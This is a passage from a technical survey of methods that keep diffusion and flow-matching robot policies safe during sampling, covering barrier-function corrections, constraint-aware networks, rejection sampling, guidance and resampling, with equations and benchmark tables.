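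The more serious limit is that braking cannot get the robot around an obstacle. If someone leaves a bottle on the path, PACS stops the arm in front of it, and the robot stays deadlocked until the bottle is removed or the policy happens to sample another route. Huang and colleagues criticize path-keeping for this. Römer and colleagues say they designed PACS for moving obstacles, and they leave replanning around stationary ones to future work.

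## Enforcing constraints while the action is being generated

A filter that brakes along the planned path gets stuck in front of a bottle because the policy has already chosen the path before the filter runs. A constraint applied during sampling can change the path while the policy is still generating it. At the first denoising steps, the plan is still mostly noise, so a small push can move it to the open side of the bottle, and the remaining steps can then produce a motion that suits that side.

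### Steering the sampler

Write the plan as a list of waypoints, $x_\tau = (x^1_\tau, \dots, x^H_\tau)$. The superscript counts motion time, so $x^5$ is where the robot should be at the fifth moment of the motion. The subscript $\tau$ is denoising time, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished plan). The method adds a correction $u_\tau$ to the learned velocity:

$$\frac{dx_\tau}{d\tau} = v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, o) + u_\tau$$

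This has the same form as the equation of a robot under control, so the barrier condition carries over. For each waypoint $k$ it becomes

$$\nabla h(x^k_\tau)^\top\big(v^k_\theta + u^k_\tau\big) + \alpha\big(h(x^k_\tau)\big) \ge 0$$

Barrier functions are easier to design here than for real robots because the correction acts directly on the waypoint and isn't limited by motor force. A waypoint can jump 30 cm between two denoising steps because it is only a number in memory. With a single constraint, a suitable correction therefore exists wherever $\nabla h$ is not zero.

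The plan starts as random noise, so some waypoints will probably start inside obstacles. The correction has to move these waypoints out before sampling ends, as well as keep the safe ones safe.

### SafeDiffuser

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, introduced this approach for diffusion planners. They call a sampling process finite-time diffusion invariant if, from some denoising step onwards, every waypoint satisfies $h \ge 0$ until the end. To achieve this, they let the model take an ordinary denoising step of length $\Delta$, from $x_{\text{old}}$ to $x_{\text{new}}$, and then solve

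$$\min_{u}\ \Big\|u - \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}}{\Delta}\Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x^k)^\top u^k + \alpha\big(h(x^k)\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k$$

At each denoising step, the sampler solves the same kind of quadratic program as an ordinary barrier filter, but uses it to correct the whole plan. It then updates the plan with the solution instead of the model's own step.

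The usual proof applies to waypoints that start outside the obstacles, but the result is weaker for waypoints that start inside one. With a linear $\alpha$, the condition makes a violation shrink exponentially, so the waypoint keeps approaching the boundary but never crosses it. Xiao and colleagues rely on the random noise that a diffusion sampler adds at each step to move the waypoint out. If a waypoint near the boundary has probability $p$ of jumping out of the obstacle at each of $n$ remaining steps, it gets out with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Their theorem therefore holds "with almost probability 1". However, samplers usually add less noise towards the end, so $p$ is not constant. A flow-matching policy adds no noise after the first draw, so the argument proves only that the violation becomes small.

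In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the correction made the constraint violation very small. In a maze with two added obstacles, the lowest constraint values were −0.98 and −0.89 for the unmodified planner, compared with values such as $-2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ and $-4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ with the correction. The corrected values are $2^{-22}$ and $2^{-21}$, the size of rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, so they are probably harmless.

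The average task score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on the variant, though scores varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain. In a simulated block-stacking task, where the constraints were limits on joint angles, the reward rose from 0.65 to 0.93. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the limits prevented collisions that would have spoiled the task.

The correction slowed each denoising step in the maze from 0.007 seconds to about 0.106 seconds. Over 256 steps, this raised the total time from roughly 2 seconds to 27.

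### Waypoints pinned behind an obstacle

Suppose a plan of 20 waypoints has to take a gripper past a bottle to a cup. In the initial noise, the waypoints are scattered on both sides of the bottle. As denoising proceeds, the plan settles on the right-hand route, but waypoint 10 started on the left. The learned velocity pushes it right, toward the bottle, and the barrier condition stops it at the surface. The finished plan runs up the right side, jumps to the left for one waypoint, and jumps back.

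Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. It is the same deadlock that occurs with an ordinary barrier filter, except that it happens during denoising. The ordinary deadlock stops the robot, but here the robot receives a plan that takes it through the bottle twice, even though every waypoint is safe.

They propose two variants that let waypoints cross obstacles early on. The relaxed variant adds a slack variable $r$ to the condition,

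$$\nabla h^\top u + \alpha(h) + w(\tau)\,r \ge 0$$

and adds $r^2$ to the cost. The weight $w(\tau)$ falls to zero during sampling, after which the constraint is strict. Extra denoising steps at the end, 50 in the maze, give the model time to repair the plan under the strict constraint.

The time-varying variant changes the constraint to $h(x^k_\tau) \ge \gamma(\tau)$. The threshold $\gamma$ starts low enough that the initial noise satisfies the constraint, and it reaches zero at $\tau = 1$. Every waypoint therefore starts inside the permitted set, so the standard invariance proof covers the whole run without relying on a waypoint jumping into the set by chance.

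In *SafeFlowMatcher*, Yang, Jang and Han (2025) measured how well this works by running each method 100 times in a maze with two added obstacles. They counted a trap whenever two neighbouring waypoints were further apart than a set threshold. The target barrier value was at least 0.01 for all the constrained methods.

| Method | Lowest barrier value | Task score | Runs with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
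| Diffusion, no constraint | −0.83 | 1.57 | 0% |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 0.01 | 1.44 | 100% |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.01 | 1.44 | 72% |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | −0.003 | 1.51 | 69% |
| Flow matching with the relaxed constraint | 0.01 | 1.40 | 12% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0% |

The two variants reduced the number of traps, but most runs still had them. The time-varying variant, which has the strongest proof of the three, was the only one to violate the constraint. The violation was small and probably occurred because the proof assumes continuous denoising time, while the computer takes finite steps.

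The task score hardly reflects the traps. A version of SafeDiffuser that used a different sampler had a trap in every run and still scored 1.58, the same as the unconstrained planner. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a robot could follow the plan.

### Generate first, then correct

SafeFlowMatcher avoids most traps by first generating a rough plan without any constraint, usually in a single large step. The waypoints are therefore in order, with neighbours close together, before any constraint is applied. A second phase starts from this plan and runs denoising time $\tau$ from 0 to 1 again. In the main experiments, this phase scales the learned velocity by $2(1-\tau)$, so the model's influence fades towards the end. Without this scaling, parts of the path drifted away late in the process, and the score fell as the number of correction steps grew.

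The constraint applies only in the second phase:

$$\nabla h^\top u + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(h-\delta)\,|h-\delta|^{\rho} + w(\tau)\,r \ge 0, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

Here $\delta$ is a safety margin. The exponent $\rho$ solves the problem that a linear condition never quite brings a waypoint out of an obstacle. Once the slack term has vanished at time $\tau_w$, a waypoint reaches the margin by

$$\tau_w + \frac{(\delta - h)^{1-\rho}}{\epsilon(1-\rho)}$$

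Suppose a waypoint is 0.04 short of the margin, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. It reaches the margin after 0.4 units of denoising time. Under a linear condition with the same $\epsilon$, it would still be about 0.015 short after a full unit. The designer has to choose $\epsilon$ and $\rho$ so that the time limit falls before $\tau = 1$, which is harder when the rough plan runs deep inside a large obstacle.

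Yang, Jang and Han report that SafeFlowMatcher generates a plan with four correction steps in 0.023 seconds, compared with 1.208 seconds for SafeDiffuser. With a general solver instead of the explicit formula, the times were 0.157 and 9.998 seconds. A single step takes about 4.7 milliseconds in both methods, so SafeFlowMatcher is faster because it uses fewer steps. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, SafeFlowMatcher scored 0.92 and SafeDiffuser 0.44, but in block stacking the scores were closer, at 0.76 and 0.72. Yang, Jang and Han ran these comparisons themselves, but Bhattacharya and colleagues have since compared both methods with their own.

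With an ideal model, the single large step lands on the average of all the demonstrated plans, because the velocity at $\tau = 0$ points there. In the bottle example, this average is inside the bottle. The correction then has to push the waypoints out, and nothing in the barrier condition makes them all leave on the same side. Consistent with this averaging, the standard deviation of the score in the maze was 0.359 for ordinary flow matching and 0.003 for SafeFlowMatcher, which suggests that nearly every SafeFlowMatcher run produced the same path. This is harmless in a maze with one good route, but it loses the variety that a generative policy is supposed to provide.

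*A Trajectory-Level Constraint Aware Framework For Safe Sampling* handles traps differently. It merges the constraints for all waypoints and obstacles into one smooth barrier function, much as Chen and colleagues did for several obstacles, and then computes one correction for the entire plan instead of deciding separately for each waypoint. Merging again loses up to $(\log M)/\beta$ of clearance for $M$ constraints, and $\log M$ is about 8 with 100 waypoints and 30 obstacles.

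### A tube that narrows during sampling

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, return to correcting the sample from the start, but with a constraint that is loose for noise and tight for the finished plan. They define

$$\tilde h(x,\tau) = h(x) + \varepsilon(\tau)$$

where $\varepsilon(0)$ is at least as large as the initial violation, $\varepsilon$ never increases, and $\varepsilon(1) = 0$. The set of points with $\tilde h \ge 0$ forms a tube around the safe set that narrows as sampling proceeds. If the noise violates the constraint by 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ falls linearly, the sampler tolerates a violation of 0.4 halfway through and 0.08 when a tenth of the process remains.

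With $\gamma = -\varepsilon$, this is the same constraint as in the time-varying SafeDiffuser. The advance is a proof for the finite steps that a computer actually takes. At each step of length $\Delta$, the correction has to ensure that

$$\tilde h(x_{\tau+\Delta}, \tau+\Delta) \ge (1-\alpha\Delta)\,\tilde h(x_\tau,\tau), \qquad \alpha\Delta \le 1$$

If $\tilde h$ is non-negative before the step, it is non-negative after it, and at the end $\tilde h = h$. The proof holds for every sequence of random noise because the computer draws the noise before choosing the correction. A controller on a physical robot can't do this because it can't measure the next disturbance before acting.

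The theorem's condition involves $h$ at the next point, which depends on the correction in a complicated way, so the program enforces a linear approximation instead. Gadginmath and colleagues found no violations in their final samples, but they do not bound the accumulated error. Since $h$ is known, the computer can evaluate it on the finished plan and reject the plan if the value is negative. The robot then needs a fallback, such as a stored failsafe trajectory.

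They also derive a bound on how far the corrections move the output distribution away from what the model learned. The bound sums the squared corrections, each divided by the squared noise level, so early corrections, made when the noise is large, add little to it. However, the derivation wrongly treats each correction as a shift independent of the noise, when the correction actually depends on it. When $\alpha\Delta = 1$, the last step can place a share of the samples exactly on the constraint boundary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence that the bound is supposed to limit is then infinite, although the bound is finite. They do not offer the bound for flow matching, which has no noise during sampling.

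Their advice on when to tighten the tube is also doubtful. They recommend tightening early because of an image-generation test, in which an exponential schedule had a maximum approximation error of 5.8 and a cubic schedule, which they describe as tightening late, had 22.7. But the cubic schedule, $\varepsilon = \varepsilon(0)(1-\tau)^3$, also tightens early. Halfway through, it allows 12.5% of the initial violation, while the exponential schedule allows 18%. The measurement also used only one noise sample, so it doesn't settle the question.

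The robot experiment used the diffusion policy for Push-T and required the action chunk to be smooth. The constraint limits the average squared change in direction and speed between successive positions:

$$h(a) = 1.5 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S-1}\big\|(a_{k+1} - a_k) - (a_k - a_{k-1})\big\|^2$$

Over 100 episodes, the unmodified policy broke this limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the corrected policy never did. Both had a mean reward of 0.92. With 100 denoising steps, generating a chunk took 63 milliseconds with the correction and 47 without it. This is the best result in this group of methods for an existing robot policy, because the correction required no retraining and did not measurably reduce performance. The constraint is mild, though. It limits an average, so a single sharp corner can use up the allowance for the whole chunk, and it doesn't cover the join between one chunk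 and the next. Gadginmath and colleagues note that collision avoidance would also require a model of how actions change the robot's state.

### Putting the robot's limits into the plan

A plan can avoid every obstacle and still be impossible to execute. *SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for planners that generate both states $s^k$ and actions $a^k$. The method requires every state in the finished plan to be safe, every action to be within the actuators' limits, and each state to follow from the previous state and action according to the robot's dynamics $f$.

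Barrier functions take care of the states and actions. For the dynamics, they add up the squared errors,

$$V = \tfrac12\sum_k \big\|s^k - f(s^{k-1},a^{k-1})\big\|^2$$

and require $V$ to shrink at a rate that grows without limit as sampling ends:

$$\dot V \le -\varphi(\tau)V, \qquad \varphi(\tau) = \frac{c}{(1-\tau)^2}$$

Integrating this from the moment $T_0$ when the correction begins gives

$$V(\tau) \le V(T_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{c}{1-\tau} + \frac{c}{1-T_0}\right)$$

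which goes to zero as $\tau \to 1$. With $c = 0.5$ and $T_0 = 0.5$, less than 2% of the error is left at $\tau = 0.9$. The barrier conditions use the same rate. Before $T_0$ the model runs without correction, so that the plan can take shape first. In the maze, this delay improved the reward.

The theorem states that the finished plan meets all three requirements if the quadratic program has a solution at every moment from $T_0$ on. Huang, Lederer and colleagues argue that a solution nearly always exists, and they found no exceptions in their experiments. The theorem again assumes continuous denoising time, and the difference between continuous time and discrete steps matters more here because the rate grows so steeply. An ordinary barrier filter is safe between checks only if the rate times the step length is at most 1. With $c = 0.5$ and 100 equal steps, the last seven steps exceed this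 limit, so the barrier condition alone is no longer enough to keep a safe waypoint safe.

In the main benchmarks, the plans nevertheless had no measurable safety violations or excessive actions, and the error in the dynamics was small. But when Huang, Lederer and colleagues trained the hopping robot's planner on only 0.1% of the data, its plans exceeded the height limit by 0.07 on average. The theorem does not depend on how well the model has learned, so the finite steps are a likely cause.

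| Task | Method | Safety violation | Action violation | Dynamics error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | Flow matching | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.43 |
| Large maze | SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| Large maze | SAD-Flower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.69 |
| Hopping robot | Flow matching | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.02 |
| Hopping robot | SafeDiffuser | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
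| Hopping robot | SAD-Flower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The hopping robot lost some reward because the height limit conflicts with jumping forward quickly. The correction increased the time per denoising step from 0.01 to 0.06 seconds, so a plan with 100 denoising steps takes about six seconds. This is far too slow for a robot that needs a new action chunk every half second. Using fewer steps saves time, and the motion stayed safe with as few as 25, but it became jittery.

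Requiring consistent dynamics also prevents traps. The robot would need an enormous velocity to reach a waypoint on the wrong side of the bottle and return, and the action limits rule that out. When Huang, Lederer and colleagues removed this requirement and kept only the barrier functions, the traps returned. The benefit depends on a good model of $f$, which they take from a simulator or learn from data.

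### Building the constraint into the network

The methods described so far can be added to an already trained model. *PolyFlow* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a flow model whose output cannot leave the permitted region. The region must be a convex polytope, a set defined by linear inequalities $a_i^\top x \le b_i$, such as a box or a straight corridor.

At each denoising step, the network predicts a direction $d$ and a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The program follows a ray from the current point $x$ in direction $d$ until it hits the boundary, at distance

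$$\lambda^* = \min_{i:\ a_i^\top d > 0} \frac{b_i - a_i^\top x}{a_i^\top d}$$

and then moves the fraction $\gamma$ of the way there. Suppose the region is a corridor with walls at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ that ends at 4 on the horizontal axis. From the point (2, 0.4) in direction (1, 0.5), the ray would reach the upper wall at $\lambda = 1.2$ and the end of the corridor at $\lambda = 2$. The boundary point is therefore (3.2, 1), and with $\gamma = 0.5$ the new point is (2.6, 0.7).

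Both the old point and the boundary point lie in the region, and a convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Every step therefore stays inside, no matter what the network predicts or how few steps there are. The proof does not rely on approximation or assume continuous time. The initial noise must also lie inside the region, so PolyFlow draws it from the largest ball that fits. The network takes the inequalities as an input, and they can change from call to call without retraining.

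Ma, Yang and colleagues tested it in a maze whose corridors they narrowed by 0.4 m after collecting the training data. The last column gives the time to generate 200 plans with each method's usual number of steps. SafeFlow is an earlier method that adds barrier corrections to flow matching.

| Method | Safe plans, usual steps | Safe plans, ten steps | Time for 200 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, no constraint | 76.5% | 84.5% | 3.7 s |
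| SafeFlow | 96.5% | 53% | 154 s |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 98% | 99% | 10 s |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 34% | 14.5% | 73 s |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 94.5% | 0% | 58 s |
| PolyFlow (ten steps) | 100% | 100% | 0.6 s |

The barrier methods did worse here than in the maze with two added obstacles. They had to represent every wall as a separate rounded obstacle, and with so many constraints the quadratic program often had no solution. Slack variables made it solvable but removed the guarantee. The collapse at ten denoising steps could also occur in robot policies, since π0 uses ten steps and π0.7 only five.

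In this comparison, PolyFlow began sampling with its route around the walls already chosen. A maze is not convex, so Ma, Yang and colleagues divided it into overlapping rectangles and assigned each waypoint to one of them, which determined which way the plan went around each wall. This was easy in the maze because the start and goal barely changed. For a robot arm among unfamiliar objects, a separate planner would have to find suitable regions and choose a route through them, which is much of the original problem. PolyFlow also has to be trained from the start with its special output stage, so it can't simply be attached to an existing VLA.

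### From a safe plan to a safe motion

The collision constraints in these methods apply to each waypoint separately, although SAD-Flower also has a dynamics requirement that does not. The robot moves through all the points between waypoints as well. Suppose a round post has a radius of 4 cm, and two successive waypoints lie 5 cm to the left and 5 cm to the right of its centre. Each waypoint is 1 cm clear of the post, but the straight line between them goes through the middle of it. Local traps produce this kind of plan.

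The line between two waypoints is safe if they are close enough together and each has enough clearance from obstacles. For example, if two waypoints are at most 4 cm apart, every point on the line between them is within 2 cm of one of them, so a clearance of more than 2 cm at each waypoint makes the whole line safe. SAD-Flower can limit the spacing, because consistent dynamics and bounded actions restrict how far the robot travels between waypoints, but the designer still has to add the clearance. SafeFlowMatcher includes a margin but doesn't limit the spacing. In PolyFlow, the line between two waypoints in the same rectangle is safe because the rectangle is convex. When the plan passes from one rectangle to the next, the line can cut the inside corner unless one of the two waypoints lies where the rectangles overlap.

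The robot also doesn't follow its plan exactly. Suppose a post has a radius of 9 cm, and the plan circles it at 0.5 m/s, staying 1 cm from its surface. If the arm approaches each target position with a lag of 0.1 seconds, its path shrinks toward a circle with a radius of about 8.9 cm, and it hits the post. Ma, Yang and colleagues observed this kind of gap in simulated walking and hopping tasks, where all of PolyFlow's plans respected the limits on height and speed, but the robots sometimes broke those limits.

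This gap doesn't arise for constraints on the commands themselves, such as the smoothness limit in the Push-T experiment or the limit Ma, Yang and colleagues placed on the combined torques of a running robot's joints. In these cases, the certified commands are the ones the policy sends to the controller, so the constraint holds if the controller accepts them unchanged.

Moving obstacles are harder to handle because the plan is safe only with respect to the positions the cameras recorded before sampling began. In the half second that π0 acts on one set of images, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 80 cm. Sampling time adds to this distance. At SafeDiffuser's 1.2 seconds per plan, the hand could have moved almost two metres before the robot starts. A designer could use the person's reachable set as the obstacle, enlarging it for waypoints the robot reaches later. But half a second ahead, that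 set is so large that few plans near a person would pass.

Xiao and colleagues leave safety between the waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions. A filter that checks the planned path and keeps a verified stop ready could do this instead, and would also cover tracking errors and people. The guarantee for the robot's motion would then come from that filter. The constrained sampler would still be useful, because it can lead the robot around a bottle that would otherwise make the filter stop the robot.

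## Drawing again until a sample is safe

A correction usually leaves the robot on the route that the policy sampled, even if that route is blocked. The alternative is to discard the sample and draw another, which may take an open route. The robot then executes exactly what the policy produced, but it may have to wait through many draws.

### The policy without its unsafe part

Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability density that the policy gives to an action chunk $a$, and let $C$ be the set of chunks that satisfy the constraint. Bhattacharya and colleagues aim for the policy's own distribution restricted to $C$:

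$$p^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,\mathbf 1_C(a)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int_C \pi(a)\,da$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1_C(a)$ is 1 for safe chunks and 0 for unsafe ones. $Z$ is the share of the policy's draws that are safe, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Safe chunks keep their relative probabilities, and unsafe chunks have probability 0.

Correcting unsafe samples gives a different distribution from redrawing them. In the earlier shelf example, the barrier filter moved three quarters of the sampled speeds to exactly 0.1 m/s, while the restricted distribution is uniform between 0 and 0.1 m/s. If a box blocks the left-hand route to the cup, the restricted distribution contains only right-hand motions.

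The restricted distribution can be worse for the task. In the shelf example, its average speed is 0.05 m/s, compared with 0.0875 m/s for the filter, so the filtered gripper arrives sooner. The argument for using the restricted distribution is that the policy's distribution encodes its knowledge of the task, so a chunk that the policy would almost never draw may clear the obstacle but miss the cup.

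This makes it useful to measure how plausible a chunk is under the policy. For a flow policy, a computer can follow the flow backwards from $a$ to the noise $z$ that would have produced it, and then calculate

$$\log \pi(a) = \log \mathcal N(z; 0, I) - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(a_\tau,\tau,o)\,d\tau$$

The integral accounts for how much the flow spreads neighbouring samples, which lowers the density. Bhattacharya and colleagues report this log-likelihood per dimension of the chunk. The value means little on its own, but a large drop after a correction shows that the policy would rarely have produced the corrected chunk.

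### Fifty draws for one safe action

Rejection sampling draws complete chunks until one passes the safety check. It reaches the restricted distribution exactly. For any set $S$ of chunks, the probability that the accepted chunk lies in $S$ is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-Z)^{n-1}\Pr(a\in S\cap C) = \frac{\Pr(a \in S\cap C)}{Z}$$

The method needs only a yes-or-no check, with no gradient, and its guarantee comes entirely from that check.

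If each draw is safe with probability $Z$, the expected number of draws is $1/Z$. When 2% of draws are safe, that means 50 draws on average, or 500 network calls at ten per draw. The number of draws also varies a lot. Fifty draws produce a safe chunk only 64% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 228 draws. A real system therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

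Repeated draws can reuse the encoded images, instruction and robot state, so only the denoising has to be repeated. Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies*, timed π0 on a recent graphics card. Reading and encoding the inputs took 31 milliseconds and the ten denoising steps took 72, so 50 draws in a row would take about 3.7 seconds. Compiling the code made a single call three times faster, which suggests roughly 1.2 seconds for 50 draws. Running draws in parallel would shorten the wait further but would need more computing power.

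*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) limits the number of rejections, then switches to a random walk inside the safe set. The method works for a Gaussian policy and a convex safe set. For general non-convex sets, such as the free space around a bottle, rejection sampling remains the main option.

### Steering by an average

Gradient guidance tries to avoid the wait by pushing each denoising step towards lower cost. Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGuide*, apply it to π0.5 and GR00T N1.6. The cost of a collision depends on the finished motion, but halfway through denoising the sampler holds only a noisy chunk $a_\tau$. They therefore estimate the finished chunk in one step,

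$$\hat a_\tau = a_\tau + (1-\tau)\,v_\theta(a_\tau,\tau,o)$$

calculate the positions the robot would pass through, and use the negative logarithm of the distance to the nearest obstacle as the cost $L$. The guided step is

$$a_{\tau+\delta} = a_\tau + \delta\,\big(v_\theta - \lambda\,\nabla_{a_\tau} L(\hat a_\tau)\big)$$

with a cap on the size of the gradient. The constant $\lambda$ sets how hard the guidance pushes.

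The weak point is $\hat a_\tau$, the average of all the finished chunks that the noisy one could still become. When the policy could still produce either route around the bottle, this average goes through the bottle. Both routes are clear of it and need no correction, but guidance computes its push from the average, a motion that the policy would never execute. OmniGuide's cost covers only points outside obstacles, on the assumption that the software rarely has to evaluate points inside them. Averaging two routes can break that assumption by putting points inside an obstacle.

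Bhattacharya and colleagues express the problem as a swapped average. For weak guidance, the correct push is the average gradient over the possible finished chunks, $\mathbb E[\nabla L(a_1)]$, where $a_1$ is the finished chunk. Guidance uses the gradient at the average chunk instead, $\nabla L(\mathbb E[a_1])$. They prove that

$$\big\|\mathbb E[\nabla L(a_1)] - \nabla L(\mathbb E[a_1])\big\| \le \frac{M}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_1 \mid a_\tau)$$

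where $M$ bounds how quickly the curvature of the cost changes. The error bound is large when the policy is undecided, and also when the cost rises sharply at the obstacle's surface. Making the cost more like a hard constraint therefore makes guidance less reliable.

The averaging also causes problems when there are no obstacles. In a task where an arm had to reach a point with its gripper facing down, Bhattacharya and colleagues found two arm postures whose gripper positions differed by 0.02 mm. Averaging the joint angles of the two postures put the gripper 31 cm away. Guidance succeeded in at most 6.7% of runs on this task.

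Guidance still often helps. Song and colleagues report that it raised success rates from 28.7% to 82.4% and safety scores from 7.0% to 81.0%, though they state that soft guidance gives no strict guarantee. They also use a form of redrawing that takes little compute: they roughly denoise several noise samples and continue from the one with the lowest cost. A learned safety value can rank the samples when the cost has no formula. In simulation, redrawing alone cut collisions by 18%, guidance alone by 34%, and the two together by 46%.

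The strength $\lambda$ is hard to set. *CAPE* (2025) notes that strong guidance pushes samples away from what the policy learned, while weak guidance fails to prevent collisions. *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy* (2026) reports both kinds of failure. In lifting tasks, the push away from an obstacle sometimes cancelled the upward motion the task required.

Guo and Kavraki provide the best evidence for guidance. They trained a diffusion policy to move an arm's gripper along the surface of an imaginary sphere, then put boxes in the way. Over 200 episodes, their guidance had a safe success rate of 71.5%, compared with 37.0% for the unmodified policy and 25.0% for correcting the finished chunk. The gripper stayed within 5 cm of the sphere in 83% of steps with guidance and 56% with the final correction. They argue that guidance keeps its corrections in line with what the policy learned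 because the policy continues denoising after each one, whereas no denoising follows a correction to the finished chunk.

With their guidance, π0 on a real arm completed 62 of 82 trials without touching a moving foam obstacle, while the unmodified policy completed three of 18. The guidance acted only in the last two of ten denoising steps. By then the policy has usually settled on a route, so the estimate is close to a real motion. But few steps remain to revise earlier decisions, as Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOSAIC*. In *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors*, Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026) stop denoising at about the moment when the routes separate. They then search near the chosen route for the most probable plan with a low cost, so they never average different routes.

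### Many samples at once

Another group of methods denoises several samples in parallel, gives each a weight, and now and then replaces low-weight samples with copies of high-weight ones. Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos (2026), in *BayesFP*, use this to sample from a soft version of the restricted distribution:

$$p(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{\beta J(a)}, \qquad \beta < 0$$

If the cost $J$ is zero for safe chunks and positive for all others, this approaches the restricted distribution as $\beta$ goes to minus infinity.

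With GR00T N1.6 and a cylinder in the way, their method reduced the collision rate from 100% to 0% and raised the success rate from 58% to 84%. With a V-shaped obstacle, which was harder, plain guidance still collided in 43% of runs and BayesFP in 14%. Four to eight samples should be enough in most of their tests, far fewer than 50.

They also prove a bound on the probability of returning a bad chunk. One part shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of samples, but another part comes from the finite number of denoising steps and does not shrink with $K$. The constants are unknown, so the bound can't be used to calculate a collision probability for a particular robot. If the policy gives almost no probability to safe chunks, the weights carry little information and the method falls back to ordinary guidance.

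Copying the best samples can also eliminate whole routes. Bodmer and colleagues compared several methods in a maze with new obstacles. An earlier method that copies the best samples succeeded in 90.9% of runs, but only 55.7% of its solutions were distinct. Their own method, MOSAIC, scores only fully denoised samples, groups them by route, and adjusts the noise separately for each group. It succeeded in 80.7% of runs with 99.5% distinct solutions, but took about twice as long as comparable methods. Gradient guidance succeeded in only 4.4% of runs, compared with 13.8% for the unmodified policy.

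The same experiment shows why plausibility also matters for safety. The policy had learned to avoid the maze's original walls, but the cost covered only the new obstacles. When Bodmer and colleagues removed the term that kept samples plausible, wall collisions rose from 3.9% to 23.2%. A robot policy also avoids many things that nobody has specified as constraints, and a correction that ignores plausibility can undo this avoidance.

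### Project, add noise, denoise again

CS-Pi, the method that Bhattacharya and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, combines rejection with projection. It works as follows:

1. Draw a chunk $\hat a$ from the policy.
2. Find the nearest safe chunk $a_c$, and measure the distance $\delta = \|\hat a - a_c\|$.
3. If $\delta$ is within a small tolerance, execute $\hat a$.
4. Otherwise, mix $a_c$ with fresh noise $\epsilon$ to get $a_n = n\,a_c + (1-n)\,\epsilon$.
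5. Denoise $a_n$ with the unmodified policy, starting at denoising time $n$ instead of 0, and return to step 2 with the result.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, five in the shelf test. If none has produced a safe sample by then, the robot can execute the projection of the last draw.

The amount of noise depends on how far the projection had to move the chunk:

$$n = \frac{k}{k+\delta}$$

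With $k = 10$, a nearly safe draw with $\delta = 2.5$ becomes a mixture of 80% projected chunk and 20% noise, so it is revised only lightly. A draw far from safe, with $\delta = 40$, becomes 20% projected chunk and 80% noise, which is close to starting over and may lead to another route.

The constant $k$ determines whether the method behaves more like rejection sampling or more like projection. As $k$ goes to 0, $n$ also goes to 0, and every round draws a new sample from pure noise. As $k$ goes to infinity, $n$ goes to 1, and the method returns the projected chunk unchanged.

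For a single round, Bhattacharya and colleagues derive the distribution of the next draw. If denoising sampled exactly from the finished chunks compatible with $a_n$, the density would be

$$q(a) \propto \pi(a)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a - a_c - \sigma\epsilon\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

This is the policy's own distribution, weighted towards a region around the projected chunk that widens as $\delta$ grows. A real flow policy is deterministic once $a_n$ is fixed, so the formula describes an idealised version of the method.

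CS-Pi can change routes, at least in the toy problem mentioned earlier, where one of two equally likely routes was blocked. Of 241 draws that landed on the blocked route, CS-Pi moved 85.9% to the open one, and exact rejection moved 92.5%. Projection, SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher (with its published settings) moved none, although all their outputs were safe. CS-Pi and rejection needed almost the same number of network calls here because half the policy's draws were already safe, and CS-Pi saves time only when safe draws are rare.

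### Results on the shelf

The main test was the shelf task described earlier, in which an arm must move a cube past unfamiliar obstacles. Each method ran on the same 150 tasks, and network calls are counted per run. Trust Sampling, one of the methods compared, is a form of guidance that takes several correction steps at each denoising step.

| Method | Safe success | Success | Collision | Network calls |
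|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 3.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 240 |
| Trust Sampling | 53.3% | 60.7% | 12.0% | 1,104 |
| Rejection, at most 100 draws | 34.7% | 68.0% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 58.7% | 6.0% | 240 |
| SafeDiffuser | 13.3% | 16.7% | 19.3% | 240 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 44.7% | 48.7% | 8.0% | 432 |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 84.7% | 3.3% | 271 |

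With rejection, the arm often collided because even 100 draws frequently contained no safe chunk. With guidance, the arm hardly ever collided, but it failed on this task because guidance pushed it away from the cube as well as from the obstacles.

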